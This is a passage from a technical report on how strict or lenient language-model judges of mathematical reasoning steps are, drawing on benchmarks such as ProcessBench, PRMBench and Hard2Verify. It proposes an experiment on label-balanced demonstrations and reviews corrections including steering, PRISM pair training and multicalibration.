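κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

With the accept-heavy set on NExT-QA, the judge agreed with the consensus on 63.5% of answers. Two raters who accepted 86% and 56.5% of answers at random would agree on 54.7%, so kappa is (63.5 − 54.7) / (100 − 54.7), or about 0.19. Kappa ranged from 0.17 to 0.36 across all conditions, while the two people had a kappa of 0.69 with each other. A judge that is often close to guessing probably scores many answers near its cutoff, where a small change in score can change the verdict, so a stronger judge's verdicts might change less.

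### One example and five draws

Ahmad and colleagues also ran the pipeline five times with a single demonstration, drawing a different one each time. On the full NExT-QA test set, the judge's acceptance rate ranged from 53.1% to 71.2%, a spread of 18 points. On MSVD-QA, the spread was 14 points. The answers could also differ between these runs, so some of this variation may come from the model that wrote them.

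Over the five draws, prompts with one example scored an average of 5.9 points higher on NExT-QA than a prompt with none, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.126). The most favorable draw scored 16.1 points higher, so testing only that draw would have overstated the average gain. Results were steadier with four examples. When the accept-heavy set is excluded, the remaining four draws differed by 4.2 points on NExT-QA and 2.1 on MSVD-QA.

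Four of the single-example draws can be compared by verdict:

| Single example | NExT-QA | MSVD-QA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.1% | 77.7% |
| Accepted | 58.4% and 63.6% | 78.7% and 78.1% |
| Rejected | 58.7% and 53.1% | 77.0% and 65.0% |

On average, the rate was 5.1 points higher with an accepted example than with a rejected one on NExT-QA, and 7.4 points higher on MSVD-QA. Ahmad and colleagues treat this as support for the direction of their main result. The support is weak because the two rejected examples gave rates 12 points apart on MSVD-QA.

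The MSVD-QA results also fit poorly with the claim that examples can only raise acceptance. The acceptance rate was almost the same with accepted examples as with no examples, and nearly all of the gap comes from one rejected example, which lowered the rate to 65.0%. It may have done so by changing the answers rather than the judge's behavior. Still, the single-example results give no reason to rule out an effect of rejected examples.

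### Other models and other scales

No published study appears to have repeated the four-example test with a step judge, with a judge known to be strict, or with current judges that score on a numerical scale. A few related studies suggest what such tests might find.

The effect worked in both directions in medical image classification. In *BiasICL*, Xu, Janizek and colleagues (2025) had commercial models look for malignant skin lesions and collapsed lungs, and varied the share of positive examples in steps, with three random draws at each step. The share of positive predictions rose and fell with the share of positive examples, and the relationship was mostly close to linear. So the one-sided result is not a general rule about examples, though it may hold for some judges.

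Current judges err in different directions. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models mark 600 answers to very hard questions, with the correct answers supplied. On items that nearly all the judge setups agreed about, every error by GPT-5.5 was a false rejection, and every error by Gemini 3.7 Flash was a false acceptance. These two models would suit a test of whether a judge's existing tendency to wrongly accept or reject determines how it responds to examples.

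Vaugrante and Hagendorff also found that longer prompts made judges stricter. False acceptances made up 81.3% of errors with a short prompt and 52.4% with a long one that contained 14 examples. The long prompt also had stricter instructions, including a rule that one critical error makes the whole answer wrong, so the examples may not have caused the shift. The shift was also small in absolute terms. The judges were right 96.5% of the time, or wrong about 21 times in 600, so it amounts to roughly six fewer false acceptances and six more false rejections.

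The nearest test for numerical ratings is an older study, *The Impact of Example Selection in Few-Shot Prompting on Automated Essay Scoring* (Yoshida, 2024), in which six versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated 72 English essays from 1 to 5. The prompts contained three example essays, each rated 4, 3 or 2, in all 27 possible sequences. With the GPT-3.5 versions, ending on a low example instead of a high one lowered the score by about 0.3 to 0.4 points. Replacing a high example with a low one earlier in the prompt changed the score by less than 0.1 points, and in one version the score went up. The number of low examples had no significant effect on GPT-4's scores.

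Yoshida's results give little support to the idea that a judge shown mostly low-scored examples will give low scores, but they come from old models rating finished essays. Researchers have varied the number of examples in step judges' prompts, but apparently none has varied only the proportion of accepted and rejected examples, so the idea remains untested for these judges.

### An experiment with step judges

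The test would need reasoning steps with reliable labels. *Hard2Verify* (2025) provides 1,860 steps from 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to difficult mathematics problems. Human annotators marked 1,080 of the steps correct and 780 incorrect. The judge would see each step with the problem and the earlier steps, always in the same wording.

The demonstrations should come in matched pairs. For the notebook problem from the first section, one version of a demonstration would contain the correct step 27 − 12 = 15 and the other 27 − 12 = 16. The experimenter could then change the number of rejections without changing the subject, length or position of the examples:

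1. Write several sets of eight paired demonstrations and make versions of each set with 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 rejections.
2. Use at least ten draws for each number of rejections. Shuffle the order, and where a set contains both verdicts, end it with each equally often.
3. Run the prompts on judges that lean toward acceptance and on judges that lean toward rejection, measured beforehand without demonstrations.
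4. Ask for yes-or-no verdicts in one run and scores from 1 to 5 in another, and record the probability of every allowed answer before the judge writes any analysis.

With five mixes and ten draws, each judge would score 93,000 steps in each format. A control should show the same example steps without their verdicts, because seeing several bad steps might lower a judge's scores even if the prompt doesn't label them as rejected.

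The main results would be the false rejection rate on the 1,080 correct steps and the false acceptance rate on the 780 incorrect ones. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) uses a similar division for judges that look for the first wrong step in a solution. The experimenter should also compare average scores and AUROC, to distinguish a shift in scores from a reduced ability to tell correct steps from incorrect ones.

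If Ahmad and colleagues' explanation is right, reject-heavy examples should lower the probability that every judge assigns to "correct" but raise false rejections mainly in the strict judges. If neither the probabilities nor the false rejections change, reject-heavy examples have no general effect on these judges. If false rejections rise even in lenient judges, the one-sided result was specific to Llama-3.1-8B or to its four examples.

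In a final stage, the experimenter would test whether changing the examples makes a search lose correct answers. They would generate one tree of partial chains, complete each chain many times to estimate which ones can still reach the answer, and have the judge score the same tree under each prompt. They would then count how often the search discards the last chain that could reach the answer, once with a fixed score cutoff and once keeping the top five chains.

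## Whether judges of reasoning steps accept too much or reject too much

That experiment requires judges already known to accept too much or reject too much. The best evidence comes from benchmarks in which people have marked which steps of written solutions are wrong. Most judges are too lenient on single steps. Some become too strict on particular material or when asked a particular question, and two of the strongest judges rejected sound solutions at a higher rate than they accepted flawed ones.

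### ProcessBench: find the first error

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, gathered 3,400 solutions by twelve open models to math problems that range from school arithmetic to olympiad level. Experts looked for the first wrong step in each, and found 2,221 flawed solutions and 1,179 sound ones. A judge must name the same step as the experts or declare that there is no error. Its score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies:

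F1 = 2ab / (a + b),

where a is the accuracy on flawed solutions and b the accuracy on sound ones.

The harmonic mean is high only when both accuracies are high. In the hardest part of the benchmark, 759 solutions are flawed and 241 are sound, so a judge that called every solution flawed would be right about whether a solution is flawed 75.9% of the time. Its score would still be 0, because b would be 0. A judge that accepted everything would also score 0, because a would be 0. If a = 60% and b = 10%, the ordinary average is 35% but the harmonic mean is 17%.

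The score doesn't show whether a judge accepts too much or rejects too much, since accuracies of 90% and 50% on sound and flawed solutions give 64% in either order. Even the separate accuracies can mislead, because the judge has to name the exact step where the first error occurs. Rejecting a correct step before that error lowers its accuracy on flawed solutions, which can make it look too lenient. Suppose a judge rejects 5% of correct steps and accepts 20% of wrong ones, with independent errors. It accepts a sound eight-step solution 66% of the time (0.95⁸), and when the first error is in step 5, it identifies that step 65% of the time (0.95⁴ × 0.8). The judge looks balanced, although it is four times as likely to accept a wrong step as to reject a correct one.

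Among 2024 models, o1-mini scored 87.9, the open model QwQ-32B-Preview 71.5 and GPT-4o 61.9. Llama-3.1-8B, the judge in the four-example experiment by Ahmad and colleagues, scored 5.1. This is another reason to doubt that its behavior is typical of good judges.

The process reward model Skywork-PRM-7B scored 70.8 on school arithmetic and 21.0 on the hardest problems. Zheng and colleagues had chosen its cutoff using the arithmetic problems, and a cutoff that suits easy problems may be wrong for hard ones. The cutoff can't explain the whole drop, since every kind of judge did worse as the problems got harder.

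### PRMBench: wrong steps that pass

PRMBench has a label for every step. Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *PRMBENCH*, took correct solutions and had GPT-4o insert errors of eight kinds, such as contradictions, missing conditions and needless steps. A solution has 13.4 steps on average, of which 2.1 are wrong. The general-purpose models received two demonstrations in the prompt. The table turns the published accuracies into error rates:

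| Judge | Type | Correct steps rejected | Wrong steps accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHFlow-DeepSeek-8B | trained | 5.0% | 87.0% |
| ReasonEval-7B | trained | 4.5% | 78.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | trained | 6.2% | 61.3% |
| Math-Shepherd-7B | trained | 48.5% | 38.9% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | prompted | 2.6% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | prompted | 11.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-4o | prompted | 17.1% | 41.8% |
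| DeepSeek-R1 (394 solutions only) | prompted | 16.9% | 39.5% |

RLHFlow-DeepSeek-8B and ReasonEval-7B accepted at least 95% of the correct steps but caught only 17% of the wrong ones on average. Overall accuracy hides these missed errors, since ReasonEval-7B was right 83.8% of the time, about as often as a judge that accepted every step would be.

The stronger general-purpose models also leaned toward accepting steps, though less heavily. Prompting a model doesn't guarantee this weaker lean, since R1-Distill-Llama-70B was about as lenient as the worst trained judges.

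Errors that a model inserts on request may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones. Some steps labeled wrong may also be right. Volunteers checked a tenth of the altered solutions and approved the change in over 92% of them. A few percent of incorrect labels can't explain why a judge accepts 79% of wrong steps, but they matter when two judges differ by only a few points.

Trained judges such as Math-Shepherd and ReasonEval-7B caught fewer errors in early steps than in later ones, while the proprietary general-purpose models caught them about equally well at every step. A search makes its first decisions on early steps, where these trained judges are weakest.

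### Zero, one or two demonstrations

Song and colleagues also varied the number of demonstrations in the prompt. Their main score in effect averages two F1 values, one for correct steps and one for wrong steps. Unlike the ProcessBench score, each F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the judge's verdicts of that type that are right) and recall (the share of steps of that type that it finds).

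| Judge | No demonstrations | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 68.1 | 68.2 | 66.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 65.3 | 64.9 | 66.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 67.8 | 67.8 | 68.8 |

The changes are small and go in both directions. The experiment varied the number of demonstrations but not their label balance, so it did not test whether mostly rejected examples make a step judge stricter.

A judge's strictness could also change with little effect on its score. With two demonstrations, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored 68.8 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 67.8. Yet Gemini rejected 11% of correct steps and accepted 50% of wrong ones, while DeepSeek-R1 rejected 17% and accepted 40%. A judge could shift from Gemini's error rates to DeepSeek-R1's and lose only one point.

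### Judges that reject too much

Math-Shepherd accepted only 51.5% of the correct steps in PRMBench, and it distinguished them poorly from wrong steps, of which it accepted 38.9%. Its training labels came from continuations, so a low score may reflect how hard the problem is to finish rather than whether the step is correct. That would produce false rejections on difficult problems, though nobody has tested this explanation on these data.

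Judges also become strict when solutions contain redundant steps. On these solutions, GPT-4o wrongly flagged 33.5% of the good steps, about twice its overall rate, and missed 29.6% of the redundant ones. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B flagged 70.6% of the good steps and 70.1% of the redundant ones, so its verdicts did not distinguish between the two. On solutions with circular reasoning, the same model flagged 74.2% of the good steps and 73.4% of the circular ones.

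The trained judges, by contrast, mostly accepted too much. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B flagged only 3.5% of redundant steps, which agrees with Lee and Yu's finding that it accepted 97% of irrelevant ones. ReasonEval-34B had caught nearly all of Lee and Yu's irrelevant steps in school arithmetic, but here it flagged 25.3% of redundant steps. Redundancy in a competition problem is probably harder to spot than an irrelevant fact in a school arithmetic problem.

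Whether a judge is too strict or too lenient can depend on the score cutoff for accepting a step, which is set outside the model. In one table of the PRMBench paper, Skywork-PRM-7B rejects 69.9% of correct steps and accepts 20.3% of wrong ones. In another, it rejects 11.5% of correct steps and accepts 57.3% of wrong ones. A different cutoff in each table would explain why the same trained judge is too strict in the first and too lenient in the second.

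### Hard2Verify: single steps and whole solutions

*Hard2Verify* contains strong models' solutions to 80 recent olympiad-level problems, including errors the models made on their own. Most of the problems ask for a proof or another open-ended answer, so a judge can't just compare the answer with a memorized one. A step also counts as wrong if it relies on a claim without enough support.

The benchmark reports the mean M and the harmonic mean H of a judge's accuracy on correct and wrong steps. From these, anyone can recover both accuracies:

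M ± √(M × (M − H)).

For GPT-5, the mean of the accuracies on correct and wrong steps (M) is 86.53 and their harmonic mean (H) is 85.83, which implies that it judges about 94% of correct steps and 79% of wrong ones accurately. The same calculation works for whole solutions, which count as flawed if any step is wrong. The published percentages are consistent with 42 sound solutions and 158 flawed ones.

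| Judge | Correct steps rejected | Wrong steps accepted | Sound solutions rejected | Flawed solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.6% | 21.3% | 6 of 42 | 10 of 158 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.9% | 21.4% | 8 of 42 | 15 of 158 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 5.5% | 38.3% | 5 of 42 | 32 of 158 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.5% | 56.3% | 1 of 42 | 65 of 158 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 85.9% | 1 of 42 | 126 of 158 |
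| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.6% | 89.9% | 1 of 42 | 132 of 158 |

All six judges are too lenient on single steps, and the weaker ones accept nearly everything. On whole solutions, though, the two best judges tend to be too strict. GPT-5 rejected 14% of sound solutions and accepted 6% of flawed ones, while Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected 19% and accepted 9%. One rejected step is enough to reject a solution, so longer sound solutions are more likely to be wrongly rejected. Flawed solutions have about five wrong steps on average, and the judge needs to catch only one to reject them. The exact rates are uncertain because there were only 42 sound solutions, but a search that drops a chain after one rejected step would also be more likely to discard longer correct chains.

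The form of the question mattered at least as much as the choice of judge. The results in the table come from a prompt that asks for a verdict on every step. When the prompt asked for the first error instead, as ProcessBench does, Gemini 2.5 Pro did not mark 20 of the 42 sound solutions as correct, up from 8. The number rose from 4 to 20 for gpt-oss-20B and from 4 to 24 for Qwen2.5-72B, but fell from 8 to 6 for GPT-5-Mini. Asking for the first error may imply that there is one, even though the prompt allows the answer "no error". Some of the failures could also be answers in an unusable format.

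The false acceptances often involve gaps in an argument. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim but proved it for only one input, and the judge Seed-OSS-36B accepted the step without mentioning the gap. More reasoning helped the judges. The harmonic mean for gpt-oss-120B rose from 61.5 at its lowest reasoning setting to 74.6 at its highest. Majority votes over up to 16 quick judgments by gpt-oss-20B brought no real improvement, which suggests that these judgments shared many errors.

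A judge's errors also depend on which model wrote the solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 92.9% of the correct steps in its own solutions, but only 85.1% of those in GPT-5's. Both Gemini and GPT-5 missed the most errors in Gemini's solutions. If a search used a model like Gemini to both propose and judge steps, the model would reject fewer correct steps and accept more incorrect ones than if it judged another model's steps.

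### Errors carried forward

Part of the leniency measured on Hard2Verify comes from how the benchmark labels steps that depend on an earlier mistake. It counts them as wrong even when the new reasoning is valid, whereas the demonstrations by Xie and colleagues usually accept them. ProcessBench avoids the issue by not labeling steps after the first error, since Zheng and colleagues consider the correctness of those steps debatable.

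The rule for labeling steps that follow a mistake can greatly change a judge's measured false acceptance rate. Suppose a ten-step solution has a mistake in step 5 that affects every later step, and a judge rejects step 5 but accepts steps 6 to 10 because the logic within each is sound. The judge has caught the only new mistake, but *Hard2Verify* counts all six steps from 5 to 10 as wrong. The judge has accepted five of them, so its false acceptance rate is 83%.

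GPT-4.1 had a similar rate, 86%, but this rule can't explain most of it, because the model found no errors in 126 of the 158 flawed solutions. The rule may explain more of Claude Sonnet 4's result. Claude accepted 56% of wrong steps but only 41% of flawed solutions, so in many solutions it rejected something but accepted other wrong steps.

If a search program drops the chain at step 5, it usually matters little whether the judge also rejects the later steps. If the program instead averages step scores, a judge that doesn't penalize later steps for relying on an earlier error lets the chain's score rise again, even though the chain will fail.

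### Models from 2026 on longer proofs

Newer judges find more errors but still miss some. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, ran GPT-5.4 mini eight times on each Hard2Verify solution and counted a step as wrong if any run rejected it. This caught around 90% of the wrong steps. Each added run can only add rejections, so false alarms rose as well. When the model rewrote each proof as separate modules before judging it, it found about as many errors with 28% fewer false alarms per solution.

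They also built a test from 100 mathematics papers with 109 errors that the papers' authors later corrected. Eight pooled runs of GPT-5.4 mini still missed roughly 40% of these errors and reported several other problems per paper. Some of those reports may be right, since the authors disclosed only the errors they knew about. The test therefore measures missed errors well but gives only an upper limit on false alarms.

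GPT-5.5 judged a smaller and better-labeled set of 16 proofs of research problems. Thirteen were flawed, with 24 errors that expert referees had described. Reading each proof directly, GPT-5.5 found 54% of the errors, and 76% of the problems it reported matched a real error. More runs barely helped, although two runs would have found 79% of the errors between them if their misses had been independent. The runs must therefore have missed mostly the same errors.

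GPT-5.5 behaved differently in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's test of short answers, where all its errors on the items with near-unanimous verdicts were false rejections. In that test, it could compare each answer with the correct one. A judge of a research proof has no such reference and will tend to accept a wrong step if it can't find the flaw. Calling a model "strict" or "lenient" without naming the task would therefore be a mistake.

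### Judged importance and measured effect

None of these benchmarks measures what a step does for the rest of the chain. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured this by sampling. Three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters each wrote ten solutions to 180 math problems. After every step, the same model continued the chain 50 times, and the program counted how often it reached the answer that the original solution had given. The effect of a step is

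A = share after the step − share before the step.

In one geometry solution, two steps began with a suspected mistake. The first concerned the problem setup in general and left the share unchanged. The second concerned the coordinates of point A and led to the discovery of a wrong sign, which raised the share from about 52% to 94%.

Du and colleagues call a step consequential if its effect is very probably larger than 0.1 in either direction. With fifty continuations, they could reliably detect only differences of about 0.28 or more, so they pooled neighboring steps when the share stayed level between them. In the smallest model's solutions, only about 2% of steps were consequential.

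They then asked four Qwen models of the same size or larger to judge the steps. The prompt contained the problem, the correct answer, the complete solution and one step, but no demonstrations. Each judge estimated A as a number from −1 to 1. They told the judges that most steps are routine and that values near −1 or 1 were only for steps that decide the outcome on their own.

To measure agreement, they ranked the steps by the size of the judged effect and checked how close to the top the consequential steps ranked. They scored this with the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages precision over all levels of recall. A random ranking scores about 0.02, and the best prompted judge, Qwen3.6-27B, scored 0.065. Because the measured effects are noisy, even an ideal judge would score only about 0.6.

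A second prompt had the judges estimate, after each step, how likely the chain was to reach its answer, and the program subtracted successive estimates. All four judges then scored between 0.018 and 0.027, essentially chance. This result is a concern because many searches rely on such forecasts. The judges scored this low even though they saw the complete solution, whereas a search would have shown them only the beginning.

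Agreement was even lower when the effect was measured on the correct answer instead of the original solution's answer. On problems from the collections that supplied the training data, only Qwen3.6-27B beat chance, scoring 0.013 against a chance level of 0.005. Training improved agreement on the original measure unevenly, to 0.28 to 0.30 for solutions that ended in a wrong answer but at most 0.10 for those that ended in a right one. Steps that lead to a correct answer seem to be much harder to recognize from the text than steps that lead to an error.

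These scores measure ranking, not whether the judges rated steps too high or too low. A step with a small measured effect can still be necessary. In the notebook problem, the solution needs the line 4 × 3 = 12, but writing it barely changes the chance of success because nearly every continuation would compute it anyway. A search that pruned steps with no measurable effect would discard most of a good solution.

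### Unfinished chains, disputed labels and unusual methods

The prompted judges in the three benchmarks read complete solutions, so a contradiction in step 9 can reveal a mistake in step 4. A search has to judge step 4 before step 9 exists. Process reward models usually score a step from the text up to that point, so switching to unfinished solutions should affect them less. Approving a correct step that can't lead to a solution, such as 5 × 7 = 35 in the Game of 24 with 4, 5, 6 and 7, also doesn't count as an error in the benchmarks.

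The most reliable labels probably come from the easier cases. For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues required three experts to agree on the first error and discarded the roughly 30% of solutions on which five experts couldn't produce that agreement. Even among the olympiad-level Omni-MATH solutions they kept, the first three experts agreed on 80% of the sound ones but only 48% of the flawed ones. Judges may well make more errors on the discarded solutions, but without an agreed label we can't tell whether a rejection is false. On PRMBench, volunteers scored 83.8 and the best judges 68.8, so people also disagreed with the labels fairly often.

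Judges are most likely to wrongly reject steps that use unusual but valid methods, and the benchmarks cover these methods poorly. PRMBench includes 165 cases with alternative correct solutions, and every prompted model scored at least 98 out of 100 on them. However, a judge that accepted everything would score 100. The solutions may also not be unusual, because one model wrote them all.

In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) had a language model sort correct solutions to the same problem by technique, to measure how varied each model's proofs were. The same sorting could provide better test cases for judges by identifying correct solutions that use a rare technique. Researchers could then compare how often a judge rejects correct steps in those solutions and in solutions that use the common technique.

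## Correcting a judge that is too strict or too lenient

A developer whose judge rejects too many good steps, or accepts too many bad ones, can balance the demonstrations over several draws, divide by the label prior, or score each step relative to the last. Other corrections act at a different point, and that point determines whether they can save a chain from pruning:

| Correction | What it changes | What it needs | Can it change which chains survive? |
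|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning before the verdict | The text the judge writes | More computation per verdict | Yes |
| Steering | The model's internal state during the review | Access to the model's internals, labeled solutions | Yes |
| Training on pairs of steps | The model's parameters | Labeled steps and a training run | Yes |
| Multicalibration | Each score, after the judge has given it | Labeled items like those in the search | Yes, if it runs before pruning |
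| Correction for averages | The reported share of accepted items | A labeled sample | No |

Papers on these methods often report "false positives" but define the positive class differently. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) calls a correct step positive, so its false positives are false acceptances. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* calls a chain with an error positive, so its false positives are false rejections. In *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, a fully correct solution is positive, and a flawed one counts as a true negative only if the judge names the first wrong step. Fewer "false positives" can therefore mean a stricter judge in one paper and a more lenient one in another. The rates below use this report's own terms.

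### Written reasoning or more examples?

The simplest change is to have the judge reason in writing before it answers. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, compared this with adding examples to the prompt. Three small Qwen3 models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, picked the better of two finished answers from the RewardBench collection and saw each pair in both orders. The accuracy of the largest model was:

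| Prompt | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 95.1% | 60.1% | 84.2% | 77.1% | 1 |
| Seven examples | 94.3% | 69.4% | 91.7% | 79.2% | 8.2 |
| Rubric | 93.2% | 68.9% | 95.3% | 78.5% | 1.3 |
| Written reasoning | 96.1% | 78.8% | 87.7% | 96.1% | 1.8 |

On average, written reasoning added 10.5 points and used 1.8 times the computation. Seven examples added 4.5 points and used 8.2 times the computation, because the model had to read all seven pairs before each verdict. In the reasoning category, which covers mathematics and code and is the closest to step judging, written reasoning added 19 points and the examples added 2.

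The exception was safety, where seven examples beat written reasoning with all three models, and a rubric did better still with the two larger ones. Jayarao and colleagues suggest that safety verdicts depend on a policy, which a rubric can spell out. A rubric may also help with a custom rule for judging steps, such as accepting a step whose only error comes from an earlier one. Even with written reasoning, the smallest model stayed below 50% on hard chat and safety.

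A judge that has to pick one of two answers cannot be too strict or too lenient, so this comparison measures only how well the judge tells the two apart. The nearest evidence for single steps is that gpt-oss-120B did better on *Hard2Verify* at higher reasoning settings.

### A strictness signal between paragraphs

A judge's written reasoning doesn't help much if it only defends a verdict the model was already leaning toward. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, from May 2026, found signs of this in Qwen3-8B, which wrote one paragraph of review per step. One solution simplified (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44 instead of x + 59, and the judge accepted the error without redoing the sum. In other cases, it rejected correct steps over wording or rounding.

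The researchers suspected that the lean was already present at the blank line before each paragraph. They looked for it in the hidden state there, meaning the list of numbers that a layer of the model computes for a token:

1. They took 500 solutions labeled as flawed and had the judge review each one 16 times.
2. They kept only solutions for which at least one review found the first error and at least one review passed everything.
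3. In those reviews, they recorded the hidden state at the blank line before the paragraph about the wrong step.
4. They averaged the states that preceded a correct rejection and subtracted the average of those that preceded a false acceptance.

The result, d, is a direction from leniency to strictness. Since both averages come from the same solutions, d should reflect the verdict more than the subject matter. The same method, applied to 500 correct solutions, gives a second direction, from false rejections to correct acceptances.

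To steer the judge, the program adds a multiple of d to the hidden state h at every blank line, then restores the original length:

h′ = ‖h‖ × (h + αd) / ‖h + αd‖.

For example, if the vectors had two numbers instead of thousands, h could be (3, 4), which has length 5, and αd could be (5, 2). Their sum is (8, 6), which has length 10, so halving it restores the original length and gives h′ = (4, 3).

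On the competition problems from MATH in ProcessBench, steering Qwen3-8B in the strict direction cut the number of flawed solutions it accepted by up to 33.3%, and steering it in the lenient direction cut the number of sound solutions it rejected by up to 56.5%. These are the best results from many combinations of layer and strength tried on the same problems, so they probably overstate the effect somewhat. The effect was strongest around layer 22 of 36. In the example above, the steered judge redid the sum and reported x + 59.

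Steering every review in the same direction reduces one error but increases the other, so the full method, VerifySteer, steers selectively. Before the review begins, a small trained network uses the hidden states for the problem and solution to estimate the probability that the solution is fully correct. VerifySteer steers toward strictness if the estimate is at most 0.5 or 0.6, depending on the judge, toward leniency if it is at least 0.7, and not at all in between. It also skips any blank line where the hidden state already points far enough in the chosen direction.

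The table compares results with and without selective steering on the same prompt. Missed first errors include cases where the judge named the wrong step, so the category is broader than false acceptances.

| Judge and test | Sound solutions rejected: before | After | First error missed: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, school arithmetic | 5.7% | 6.2% | 41.5% | 35.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, Omni-MATH | 24.5% | 22.8% | 41.4% | 38.2% |
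| Qwen3-8B with reasoning, *Hard2Verify* | 21.4% | 23.8% | 82.0% | 78.5% |
| FARE-20B, *Hard2Verify* | 23.8% | 19.0% | 71.5% | 62.7% |

The judges missed fewer errors in every row, while false rejections changed little in either direction. FARE-20B, a model already trained as a judge, improved the most. It found the first error in 59 of the 158 flawed solutions, up from 45, and wrongly rejected 8 of the 42 sound ones, down from 10. A majority vote over eight FARE-20B reviews lowered false rejections to 12.7% but left missed errors at 71.7%, which suggests that the false rejections were partly random and most of the missed errors were not.

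The same experiments show that a strict instruction can backfire. One prompt told the judge to recalculate each step and to "be as critical as possible". On the MATH problems, Qwen3-1.7B then rejected 41.6% of sound solutions, up from 15.8%, but still missed the first error in 82.0% of flawed ones, down from 85.5%. With Qwen3-8B, the same prompt reduced both kinds of mistake.

In these tests, the judge and the small network that chose the steering direction always received complete solutions. Using the method in a tree search would require retraining that network on partial chains. Steering also requires access to hidden states, which providers of closed models do not offer.

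### PRISM: training on pairs of steps

Agrawal and colleagues retrain the judge with PRISM, a method meant to correct lenient process reward models. They trace the leniency partly to training data such as PRM800K, a collection of solutions with human-labeled steps. In PRM800K, 73.1% of the steps are correct but only 14.2% of the solutions are fully correct, because a flawed solution usually contains many good steps. A model that learns to label each step separately can do fairly well on such data by favoring the label "correct".

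PRISM trains on pairs instead. Both halves of a pair share the problem and the earlier steps, but one continues with a correct step and the other with a wrong one. If r is the model's score, the training loss is

L = −log σ(r(correct step) − r(wrong step)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The loss is 0.67 when the judge gives the correct step 0.85 and the wrong one 0.80, and 0.72 when it gives the correct step 0.40 and the wrong one 0.45. Adding 0.1 to both scores would not change the loss in either case. The training therefore rewards scoring the correct step higher by a wide gap, but it does not constrain the absolute level of the scores.

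PRM800K's labels yield about 26,000 pairs. Agrawal and colleagues increased the total to about 220,000 by also using later steps from the same solution as wrong next steps. In the notebook problem, the correct step after 4 × 3 = 12 is 27 − 12 = 15, and 15 ÷ 5 = 3 could serve as the wrong step because it comes too early. This method needs no new human labels, but it might teach a judge to reject valid shortcuts. Agrawal and colleagues did not test for this separately.

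Training goes from easy pairs to hard ones. The first stage uses pairs in which the model already scores the correct step at least 0.5 higher, and later stages use gaps down to 0.1. Agrawal and colleagues drop pairs that the model ranks the wrong way round because they consider them too hard to learn from reliably. On PRMBench, they compared several ways of training Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B further:

| Further training | Correct steps rejected | Wrong steps accepted |
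|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 69.3% |
| Larger dataset, each step labeled separately | 6.0% | 67.0% |
| 12,000 pairs, no stages | 7.1% | 61.1% |
| PRISM: 132,000 pairs in stages | 12.7% | 47.1% |

Extra data alone changed little, so the pairing seems to matter. PRISM's reported trade-off between the two errors was also better than the original model's over a range of cutoffs, so PRISM did more than lower all the scores.

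The added strictness also makes PRISM reject more correct steps. On an average PRMBench solution, it catches about half a wrong step more than the original model but rejects about one more correct step. If a search drops a chain after any rejected step and the errors are independent, a correct ten-step chain would survive 64% of the time with the original model and 26% with PRISM. A search that ranks candidates instead would avoid this loss. Agrawal and colleagues report accuracy gains of up to 22% in beam searches of that kind.

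The trade-off was worse on ProcessBench's harder problems. On the OlympiadBench problems, the share of sound solutions that the model rejected rose from 14.5% to 27.4%, while the share of first errors it missed fell from 45.4% to 41.5%. The combined score fell from 66.7 to 64.8. The first two comparisons assume that the headings of the two accuracies are swapped in the paper's table, as they appear to be, since the text describes the opposite trend.

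Agrawal and colleagues argue that false acceptances do more harm than false rejections, and they prove a version of this for choosing among N finished solutions with an accept-or-reject judge. If the judge never rejects a correct solution, the chance of choosing a correct one approaches

p / (p + (1 − p)a)

as N grows, where p is the share of correct solutions and a is the false acceptance rate. With p = 0.2 and a = 0.25, the limit is 50%, however many solutions the program samples. False rejections alone only cause delay. If the judge rejects half of the correct solutions but accepts no wrong ones, 20 samples contain an accepted correct solution 88% of the time, and 50 samples do so 99.5% of the time.

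The proof assumes an unlimited supply of new, complete solutions. A tree search that prunes a correct partial chain loses every solution that could have continued from it, and may run out of budget before finding another correct path. The claim that false rejections only cause delay therefore doesn't apply to pruning.

### Multicalibration: different corrections for different groups

A developer who can't retrain the judge can correct its scores afterward. Applying the same correction to every step can miss errors that cancel out. Suppose a judge gives each of 100 steps a score of 0.8, and 80 of them are correct, so its calibration looks perfect. If 45 of the 50 long steps are correct but only 35 of the 50 short ones are, the long steps should have scored 0.9 and the short ones 0.7.

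Multicalibration requires scores to be calibrated within many such groups at once, and within each range of scores. If f(X) is the score of item X, Y is 1 for a correct item and 0 otherwise, and g(X) is 1 for members of a group, the condition for every group g and score range I is

|E[(Y − f(X)) × g(X) × 1{f(X) in I}]| ≤ α τ_g.

Here E is the average over all items, 1{…} is 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise, α is the allowed error, and τ_g adjusts for the random variation expected in that group.

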